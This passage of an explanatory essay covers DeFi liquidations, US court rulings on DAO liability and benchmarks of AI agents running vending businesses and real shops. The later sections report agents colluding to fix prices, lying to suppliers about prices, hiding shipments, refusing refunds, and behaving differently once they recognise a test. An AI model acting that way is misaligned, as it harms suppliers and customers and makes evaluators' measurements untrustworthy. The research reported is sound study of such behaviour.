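Orderly liquidations attract less attention than failures but are far more common. *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) found that Maker's mechanism worked well most of the time but broke down in March 2020. Even then, decentralized exchanges handled record volumes without interruption, according to Consensys' *How the Ethereum Blockchain Network Performed During the Global Market Shocks*. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) records 886 liquidations by Aave's contracts on Arbitrum alone on 10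 October 2025. Two months later, *A Cross-Chain Event-Driven Data Infrastructure* reported that the current version of Aave had almost no uncovered debt.

Aave still depends on a few buyers. In a sample of 18,750 liquidations from 2023, 2024 and 2026, five liquidators carried out 46 percent, according to *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026). That is less concentrated than Maker in 2020, which had four bidders, but trouble at two or three firms could still affect liquidations in a crash.

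Liquity, a stablecoin protocol launched in April 2021, arranges buyers for collateral in advance so that it does not have to find bidders in a crisis. People deposit its stablecoin, LUSD, in a "stability pool". If a borrower owes 1,000 LUSD and the value of their ether collateral falls below 110 percent of the debt, to $1,090 for example, the contract cancels the debt with 1,000 LUSD from the pool and gives the ether to the depositors, who gain about 9 percent. If the pool is empty, the other borrowers take over the debt and the collateral. Liquidations covered their debts in the crash of May 2021, six weeks after the launch.

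No vote can change Liquity's original contracts, and its team can't pause them. This rules out both a takeover like the one at Term Finance and an emergency repair. When the team found a flaw in the second version in early 2025, it had to ask users to withdraw and then launched a corrected copy. Liquity shows that an institution can run without governors if its task is narrow and its designers foresee the main danger. But it still relies on an oracle, and it can't add a new kind of collateral when conditions change, which Maker's members were able to do.

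### Three causes of failure

The failures above have three causes, which often occur together and call for different remedies.

| Cause | Examples | Possible remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software has a wrong view of the world | Maker's late prices; USDe on Binance; completed orders at Knight | Compare several sources | A real crash can look like an error |
| A rule operates outside the conditions it was made for | Maker's auctions without rival bids; Balancer's rounding | Set limits beyond which the software stops | Stopping can also cause losses |
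| Many programs react to one another | The forced sales of October 2025 | Require larger safety margins or arrange buyers beforehand | Users have to tie up more money |

The right remedy depends on the cause of the failure. A perfect price feed would not have prevented the zero bids in Maker's auctions, because the bidders knew what ether was worth. Testing Hyperliquid's software on one account at a time could not reveal what would happen when it closed thousands of accounts together. Some remedies also conflict. A protocol that waits for several sources to agree on a price is harder to manipulate with false prices, but it liquidates later in a real crash.

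### Speed

Fast liquidation protects lenders. In Ben's example, a bank that took two days to decide could easily miss the interval between $1,500 and $1,260. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that crypto exchanges must restore solvency immediately and by rule, because they often can't recover the money later. Negotiation works better when the lender knows the borrower and can wait. An anonymous account on Aave gets no margin call, but Trump Media reportedly got one and paid $25 million (Daodu 2026, *How Low Could Bitcoin Go Before Trump Media Faces Another Margin Call?*).

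The worst losses occurred where one part of a system ran much faster than the part meant to check it. At Maker, one price update could trigger hundreds of liquidations while rival bids waited in a queue. At Knight, the router sent thousands of orders in the time it took someone to read a screen. Slowing everything down would solve this, but so would an automatic limit that works as fast as the process it controls.

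Such a limit is useful only if stopping is safe. Knight could have disconnected its router and would have missed some trades. A lending protocol that halts liquidations in a crash protects borrowers from an incorrect price, but if the price is right, its lenders' losses grow until someone restarts them. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which mistake would be worse, because nobody will have time to work it out during the crash.

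## Court rulings and legal forms: who answers for a DAO

People who lose money through a DAO need someone to sue. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued, and its shareholders normally risk only what they paid for their shares. Most early DAOs never registered as a legal entity of any kind, and some founders hoped this meant nobody would be liable. American judges and regulators have mostly treated such DAOs as groups of people who may have to pay, but they disagree about who belongs to the group.

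### The SEC's report on The DAO

The SEC gave the first official answer in July 2017, a year after the theft from The DAO. It concluded that The DAO was an unincorporated organization that had sold securities without registering them. Under a 1946 Supreme Court test, an arrangement counts as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

The SEC considered The DAO's votes too weak to serve as a defence. Investors who run a business themselves aren't relying on others, but The DAO's token holders depended on Slock.it, its founders and the curators. The curators controlled which proposals reached a vote, and thousands of holders using pseudonyms had little chance of combining to take control.

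The SEC brought no charges. It issued its report as a warning to the industry, not a ruling, and did not determine who would have had to pay.

### Ooki DAO: papers served through a chat box

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, a company that ran a protocol for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 they transferred the protocol to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), sued the DAO in September 2022 for running an unregistered trading business without checking its customers' identities.

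The CFTC could find nobody to accept the court papers. According to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, it submitted them through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted them on Ooki's discussion forum. The court agreed that this gave the DAO proper notice. The lawyer who posted a court order on Arbitrum's forum in 2026 used a similar method.

Nobody went to court to defend Ooki DAO. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, said in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that doing so might have identified a person as a member and made them personally liable.

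In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment against the DAO. The law applies to any "person", a term that includes associations, and the judge found that Ooki qualified as an unincorporated association. Token holders used their votes to control the keys that could change the code, pause trading and direct users' deposits. This power to override the software helped make the group responsible for what the software did. The penalty was $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations.

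The court also ordered the website to be shut down. According to the CFTC (2023), the order extended to outside companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name. This gave the judgment some force even if nobody paid the fine.

The CFTC called the decision precedent-setting, but the judge had assumed that the agency's allegations were true because no defendant disputed them. Outside groups, including a16z and the investment firm Paradigm, contested the legal definition, though. The judgment settled the case against Ooki as an association without deciding which members would have to pay personally.

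In a related settlement with the founders, the CFTC had counted token holders as members once they voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because this would discourage people from participating in governance. That is a serious objection, since so few token holders vote already.

### Sarcuni v. bZx DAO: every holder a partner

In November 2021, a hacker sent an infected Word document to a developer at the same DAO, then called bZx. The document exposed a key that controlled users' money on two blockchains, and users lost about $55 million. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the victims alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen of them, who had lost $1.7 million in total, sued for negligence.

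They argued that the token holders formed a general partnership. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to be. Each partner is liable for all the partnership's debts. Someone with $50 of tokens could therefore, in principle, have to pay the whole $55 million and then try to recover most of it from the other partners.

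In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the founders argued that treating token holders as partners would radically expand partnership law. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California disagreed. Holders could propose and vote on how to run the business, and they could vote to distribute the treasury among themselves. The founders had also chosen not to register the DAO in a form that limited its members' liability. The judge quoted co-founder Kyle Kistner's public explanation that regulators could not make the founders comply because "we've given it all to the community".

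On this reasoning, anyone who held the token was a partner. The judge let the claims against Kistner and two investment companies proceed, but dismissed those against bZeroX and another of the founders' companies because the victims hadn't adequately alleged that either was a partner. The judge also dismissed the claims against Bean, on other grounds.

The ruling did not establish that anyone had been negligent or was a partner, because a judge at this stage must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations. For this reason, the law firm Dechert warned against hasty conclusions in *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*.

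### Samuels v. Lido DAO: the holders who count

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's governance tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued. He argued that Lido had sold unregistered securities and that its large investors were partners who shared the liability.

Lido's members had to decide whether to respond to the class action. A forum proposal, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, pointed out that not responding had not helped Ooki. In July 2024 the members voted to pay up to 200,000 Dai to a company, Dolphin, which would argue that Lido was not a legal entity. Dolphin told the court that Lido was autonomous software and that its votes were just "polls", although one of those votes had appointed Dolphin.

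In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument. Lido allegedly had a treasury, made decisions by vote and employed more than 70 people, which the court called "the actions of an entity run by people".

The defendants argued more persuasively that Lido did not have the form of a partnership, because partners normally have to approve each new partner, while anyone can buy Lido's tokens. The judge answered that partners can agree to different rules, even unwritten ones, and that the founders had plausibly done so by making the tokens tradable. The judge also found it irrelevant that Lido had not yet shared out any profits, since profit-sharing is evidence of a partnership rather than a requirement.

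Samuels's theory covered only holders who could take a meaningful part in running Lido. Paradigm had bought 10 percent of the tokens and helped with research and code. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had spent $70 million and promised to take part in governance. Dragonfly had used its votes to approve the sale of more tokens to itself. The court kept all three in the case but dismissed a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens and that one of its founders praised Lido.

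This narrower theory also avoids a tension between securities law and partnership law. The SEC's case against The DAO depended on holders having too little control, while a partnership depends on partners taking part in management. If every holder is a partner, it is hard to see whose efforts a passive investor relies on. Under Samuels's theory, small holders are investors and large active ones are partners. The judge accepted that Samuels himself need not be a partner.

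The three theories give different answers for the same holder.

| Holder | CFTC in 2022: those who vote | Sarcuni: all holders | Samuels: those able to take a meaningful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small holder who never votes | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Small holder who always votes | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
| Large fund that votes and advises | Liable | Liable | Liable |

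Samuels's theory places liability on those with the most influence, but it may encourage large funds to say little and not vote, as Robot Ventures' dismissal suggests. Under this theory, a DAO with thousands of small holders could also have no obvious partners apart from its founders.

The judge expressly left open whether the partnership was narrower, perhaps including only the founders, or broader. A lawyer quoted by DL News stressed that the decision only let the case continue and set no precedent. The latest step listed on Law360's page for *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* is a law firm's January 2025 request to help lead the suit, which is weak evidence that no major ruling has followed.

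### Cases since Lido

Some DAOs now deal with the authorities. The SEC settled with Mango DAO in 2024 (Goodwin, *Digital Currency & Blockchain 2024 Year End Review*, 2024), after its members had voted to offer a settlement.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property that the US government could block under sanctions, because nobody could own or control them. The ruling marks a limit to the reasoning in Ooki, where people held keys that could change the code, although it did not concern liability for losses.

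In November 2025, investors sued OceanDAO, two related organizations and their founders in New York. According to Goodwin's *Digital Currency & Blockchain Quarterly Litigation Update* (2026), they allege that the founders falsely presented the project as a DAO, moved more than 660 million tokens reserved for the community into a company with one director, and sold most of what they got in exchange. The defendants planned to dispute the court's jurisdiction. If the allegations are true, the founders already exercised the control that the token holders supposedly had, and the investors would have little need to argue that the project was a partnership to hold the founders liable.

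### Wyoming's two legal forms

In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman points out that later buyers could take on potentially limitless liability if they became partners. The remedy is to register an entity that protects its members from liability. Wyoming has created two legal forms for this purpose.

| | DAO company (2021) | Decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (2024) |
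|---|---|---|
| Members needed | One | At least 100 |
| Formation | File articles, appoint a local agent and identify the smart contracts that run the company | Agree on a common nonprofit purpose; no founding document to file |
| Profits | Members may receive them | Must go to the nonprofit purpose, though members may get reasonable pay for services, including voting |
| Members' liability | Normally limited to what they put in | Not liable merely for being members |

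The 2021 form is a limited liability company with extra rules. Members owe one another no duty of loyalty unless the company's documents impose one, but they must act in good faith. As passed, the law allowed members or an algorithm to manage the company, but an algorithm only if people could update its smart contracts. Liquity's original contracts, which nobody can change, would not have qualified. A company that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year must dissolve.

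The 2024 form suits a large DAO whose members don't know one another, because the association can exist without a public filing and its rules can be written into smart contracts. Uniswap's members voted to adopt it in 2025. The main drawback is that the association can't pay dividends, which many token holders hope for.

Other DAOs stay unregistered and put their staff and contracts in separate foundations. Lido's token holders keep control of the treasury and can intervene in the foundations they fund, according to Lido's *Recap* (2026). A foundation gives outsiders a party to contract with, but it doesn't necessarily protect the token holders. In the Samuels case, the judge gave little weight to the companies set up to run Lido's website, because those companies had denied in their own documents that they controlled the DAO.

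### A company with no people

Wyoming's forms give people a legal entity to act through. In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing American law already allowed a company to continue after its last member left. Suppose that Eva forms a limited liability company and is its only member. She signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides, transfers the program and some money to the company, and then resigns. The company can still own property and make contracts, but the program now makes its decisions and so can act through a legal person without being one itself.

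The obvious obstacle is a model statute, followed by many states, under which a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern replied that an operating agreement could override this rule, because it isn't on the statute's list of rules that such agreements can't change. If a court disagreed, Eva could form two companies, make each the sole member of the other and resign from both. Each company would still have a member, but no human would belong to either.

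Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in 2018 that such "algorithmic entities" were possible and warned that criminals would find them useful. Prison doesn't deter a program, and a program can copy itself or move to another jurisdiction if authorities try to shut it down. States compete for company registrations and seldom require firms to disclose who controls them, so officials might not notice that no person controls a firm. LoPucki doubted that any one state could stop algorithmic entities by changing its own law.

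Other lawyers deny that the statutes allow it. Matthew Scherer argued, also in 2018, that Bayern had read a gap in the drafting as a power no legislature meant to grant. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, and the 90-day rule gives a company time to find a new member or wind up its affairs.

No court appears to have decided the question. Bayern's reading of the list is plausible, but the DAO cases suggest judges would be reluctant to accept the result. In both Ooki and Sarcuni, the judges treated the founders' wish to escape regulation as a point against the DAO, and Eva's resignation would look similar. LoPucki's warning doesn't depend entirely on Bayern being right. If Eva stayed on as the only member and never looked at what the program did, the company would satisfy the statute and behave in much the same way. But a court could still find her, although limited liability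 might protect her savings.

### Legal persons and group agents

None of these rulings shows that a DAO is a group agent. In California, two friends who run a market stall for profit are partners even if they disagree about most things and have no procedure for forming joint views. The judge in the Lido case needed to find only that some people had plausibly joined together to run a business to make money, an aim that could belong entirely to the individuals. A court can decide that they should bear a loss without deciding whether the organization has a mind of its own.

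Legal personhood doesn't require group agency either. A registered company with one owner and no staff is a legal person, but on Pettit's account it is not a group agent. Eva's abandoned company would have no members to go along with its decisions, so it wouldn't be a group agent, though its software might be an agent if it pursued goals flexibly enough.

A group can also act as an agent without legal status. Lido's decision to hire Dolphin is better evidence of agency than the ruling that followed. The proposal compared the risks of answering the lawsuit with those of ignoring it, drawing on what had happened to Ooki, and the members shortened their usual schedule to meet the court's deadline. Votes in favour came to only 51.2 million of the billion tokens, so a few large holders may have made the choice. But someone had to state on the DAO's behalf that it did not legally exist, and the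 members had a procedure for authorizing that statement.

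## Simulated businesses run by AI agents

A company like Eva's, which a program runs after its last member resigns, would do only as well as the program managed it. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well AI agents manage businesses by having them run simulated ones. Software simulates the suppliers and customers, simulated months pass in a few hours, and every agent starts with the same amount of money.

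### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that also runs real shops with AI. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It can search the web for wholesalers, email them orders, and check its storeroom and bank balance. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, fills the machine, sets prices and collects cash on the first agent's instructions. The main agent has access to only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, roughly 20,000 words, but it can keep notes.

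Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, using facts about real wholesalers. A formula decides what customers buy, based on each product's reference price, its normal sales and how strongly sales react to price. Suppose a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2, and each 1 percent rise in price cuts sales by 1.5 percent. At $2.20 the agent would sell 8.5 cans a day, before adjustments for factors like weather and season.

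A run ends after 2,000 messages or when the agent fails to pay its fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, o3-mini $907 and GPT-4o $335, which is less than it started with. The one person who tried the task ended with $844 after five hours.

Even successful models tended to stop working before the end of a run. Sonnet's sales lasted 102 simulated days on average, about 82 percent of a run. o3-mini did well at first but later spent long periods waiting for the next day while the daily fee reduced its balance. Sonnet's memory had filled up around day 51, long before its sales stopped, and across models there was almost no correlation between when memory filled and when sales stopped, so a full memory doesn't explain the pattern.

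Other runs broke down early, usually over a trivial mistake. The agent knew when its goods were due, assumed they had arrived that morning, and told its helper to restock before they came. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 days, the agent decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. It still had $476 when it reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, threatened to sue a supplier that had delivered, and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second.

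Maker's contracts also acted on false information in March 2020, when their price feed lagged behind the market. A contract applies its rules normally again once it has the right price, but these agents took further actions based on their mistake and rarely recovered.

### Scores in late 2026

The 2025 scores are now out of date because Andon Labs has replaced the original benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version that lasts a full simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. Only money in the bank counts towards the score, so the results aren't comparable with those of the first version.

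Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had made just over $8,000. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the best score was about twice that by mid-November. The table combines that article's figures with those in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
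| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The best models no longer become less active over the year, as their predecessors did. According to Andon Labs, they use their tools at a steady rate throughout and differ from weaker models mainly in getting better prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the top score. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than having a person play the game.

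Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, although Anthropic released it after Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. 新智元 reports that it recognized the test and remembered from the published paper that each product had a reference price, base sales and a sensitivity to price. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained so weakly that it paid 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the reason for the low score, but the score still reflects the model's suspicions about the test as well as its ability to run a business.

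### AutoVend: twenty machines and a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days in factories, offices, housing and other sites. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. Stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and the agent is fined 1,000 yuan for selling an expired item.

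The researchers modelled demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines. The model predicted total sales in later data to within 0.7 percent, though it was much less accurate for a single machine in a single week. The researchers assumed how customers respond to prices and did not check that assumption against real sales.

Researchers compared five AI models, each run three times, with a conventional program. The program uses the past 30 days of sales to decide how much to order, balancing the risk of running out against the cost of spoilage. It restocks weekly and tests price changes.

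| Manager | Final net assets (yuan) | Shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 89% | 0.60% |
| Conventional program | 210,970 | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 42% | 0.60% |

All 15 AI runs made a profit, but only the three by GPT-6.1 Sol beat the simple rule-based program. Several of the other models are cheap ones, and the test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, so it doesn't show that the best agents of late 2026 would lose to such a program. GPT-6.1 Sol earned about 2.9 times as much as DeepSeek's model but cost about 80 times as much to run.

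The agents had trouble coordinating the warehouse with the machines. Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines were empty on a quarter of site-days, even when the warehouse held suitable goods. DeepSeek's model spent 35 yuan to revisit one campus machine after a day and add four items, though the machine had earned only 5.14 yuan since the last visit. Even GPT-6.1 Sol could have earned more by moving its products between sites, and it matched products to sites less well than the conventional program did.

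Some agents repeated mistakes, even ones they had corrected. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product in each of four deliveries when only three units were left. It fixed the error immediately, then made the same four requests five days later. Kimi K3 ordered an identical bundle of 21 products six times, including 80 more units of a product that was not selling, when it already had 2,158 of them. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Seasonal changes may explain part of the slowdown, but it gives no sign that the agents were learning to run the business better.

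The program's second place is limited evidence that a business needs fixed rules more than judgment, because the same researchers designed both the program and the world in which it operated, even though the program used only information that the agents could also see. Economists have also studied stock control for decades. An agent's flexibility should be more useful when something happens that nobody wrote a rule for, as when Maker's auctions attracted no rival bids, but AutoVend contains few such surprises.

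### Competing agents and price-fixing

TheAgentCompany gives agents tasks inside a simulated company. Shi and colleagues distinguish such tests from those in which costs build up day after day. An organization also has to deal with others, which Vending-Bench Arena tests by keeping the running business and adding rivals. Each agent has its own machine at the same location and is scored separately, but the agents can email, trade with and pay one another.

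In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account that Sol proposed all three charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose three sellers offer a drink that costs them $1.50, and 90 customers a day always buy the cheapest one, splitting evenly when prices are equal. If all three charge $2.15, each makes 65 cents on 30 drinks, or $19.50 a day. A seller who drops to $2.14 makes 64 cents on all 90, or $57.60 a day, until the others notice. The same temptation to undercut breaks up many human cartels. According to TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

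Models differ widely in how readily they fix prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena runs, while Opus 4.8 joined when invited and GPT-5.5 always refused. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude, so the evidence for a difference is moderate.

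In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" in its reasoning. It later considered proposing a price agreement under the name of "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to induce it to do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm, and warns against reading too much into one test.

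Later models colluded less. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Opus 5.5 then played four games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and no cartel formed. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games.

### Lies to suppliers

All three of those models still deceived their suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

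In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these amounts "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refund requests.

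The instructions may encourage such conduct. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be judged "solely" on its bank account balance and mentions no duty to suppliers or competitors, so a model may take the exercise for a game in which bluffing is allowed. But owners also give human managers profit targets, and expect them to stay within the law without a reminder. Lying can lower one supplier's price, as the soda example shows, but GPT-6 Astra never lied and still made more money than any of the three models that did.

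It is harder to judge whether an agent would behave the same way in a real business. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only "part of the simulation anyway", which suggests that it might treat real customers better. But a model that expects examiners to read its reasoning might behave worse once it thinks nobody is watching. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which the model's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts. Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse.

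### What a simulation leaves out

In a simulation, researchers can run several models through the same months and repeat each run, which they can't do with a real shop. The comparisons between models are therefore fairly trustworthy, and so is the evidence that the best ones can now work steadily for a simulated year. The dollar amounts are a much weaker guide to what an agent would earn in a real business.

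The vending simulation supplies customers, whereas a real business has to find them. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI models start businesses with real money, the listed ventures have made few sales and lost money. The vending scores also leave out the cost of the AI, which Andon Labs calculates at $810 in fees per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol.

Dishonesty is also less risky in the simulation. The supplier that matched a false price of $1.00 could not check it with a colleague in the trade. In a real market, suppliers who caught an agent lying might demand payment in advance or stop dealing with it. Price-fixing is a crime in many countries, but no competition authority can fine an agent in the Arena or prosecute its owner. The cartels therefore show what agents may do when nobody enforces the rules, but not whether enforcement would deter them.

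The simulated suppliers try to cheat the agent by quoting absurd prices or substituting a different product, but the designers chose these tricks in advance. A real customer who wants free goods can try a new story every day and tell other customers which one worked.

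## Real shops and companies run by AI agents

Real customers have been much harder for AI agents to handle than simulated ones. In early 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Companies have since put agents in charge of a gift shop, a café and several online start-ups. Most of these businesses lost money, and people did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests.

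### Project Vend's first shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop run by an AI agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. Andon Labs, a start-up that partnered with Anthropic on the project, charged it an hourly fee for restocking the fridge. The customers were real, but Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

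Claudius found unusual goods well, such as Dutch chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful items, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take it for free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After someone jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying a large batch of cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

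Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. It offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. With that discount, a shop has to price its goods a third above cost to break even. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and later announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

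On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with someone at Andon Labs who did not exist. When a real employee corrected Claudius, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to be a person and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. The next day, it noticed that it was April Fool's Day and invented a meeting at which Anthropic's security staff had explained its behavior as a joke. It then recovered. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended. The recovery is only partly reassuring, because Claudius replaced one false belief with another instead of checking the facts.

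An earlier Claude model had made a good profit in the Vending-Bench simulation, but the customers there could not ask for a discount.

### An AI manager over an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic then gave Claudius better tools and newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this second phase, says that Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, look up prices in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

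Anthropic also gave Claudius two colleagues. Clothius designed T-shirts, stress balls and other merchandise. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. In one message, Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and banned profit margins below 50 percent. Sales stood at $2,649.20, and Cash miscalculated the amount still needed by about $64.

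Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Cash arrived as chief executive, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money despite Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses, and the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

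A fixed procedure seems to have helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucratic checklists, which preserve what an organization has learned from its mistakes. The comparison is plausible, but Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and staffing during the same months, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

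The agents were still easy to lead astray. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and one side would pay the other the difference between the fixed price and the market price. If onions had risen to 80 cents a pound, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. Cash withdrew the offer after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans this kind of bet on onions. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

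Claudius also misunderstood who was in charge. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the same one. The joke escalated until Claudius announced that a staff member named Mihir was the elected head of the business. Anthropic's team had to put Cash back in charge.

Anthropic later lent the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock. Among other methods, they forged a document in which a board suspended Cash's authority to approve decisions, and Cash accepted it. A DAO's contract would at least have checked whether a vote had taken place, which neither agent could do from a document.

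### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. It signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The agent designed the brand, chose the stock and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and watched the shop through security cameras. Pirate Wires (2026) visited the shop and reported that Luna had also hired three people. Legally, they worked for Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay.

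Luna soon made mistakes. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, lists false statements about the shop and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports scheduling errors and large, unnecessary orders. It also reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and the shop did not make a profit in that time.

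By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, according to an SFGate reporter who visited the shop and is quoted on Slashdot. Some of the missing $40,000 must have paid for fitting out and stocking the shop, so the running losses were smaller than that. But the reporter also found that sales were far below the cost of running the AI, and that the shop was empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. Buying a can of Olipop, a soda, meant picking up a telephone and asking Luna, which replied that it didn't sell lollipops. The clerk at the counter could have made the sale faster but wasn't allowed to.

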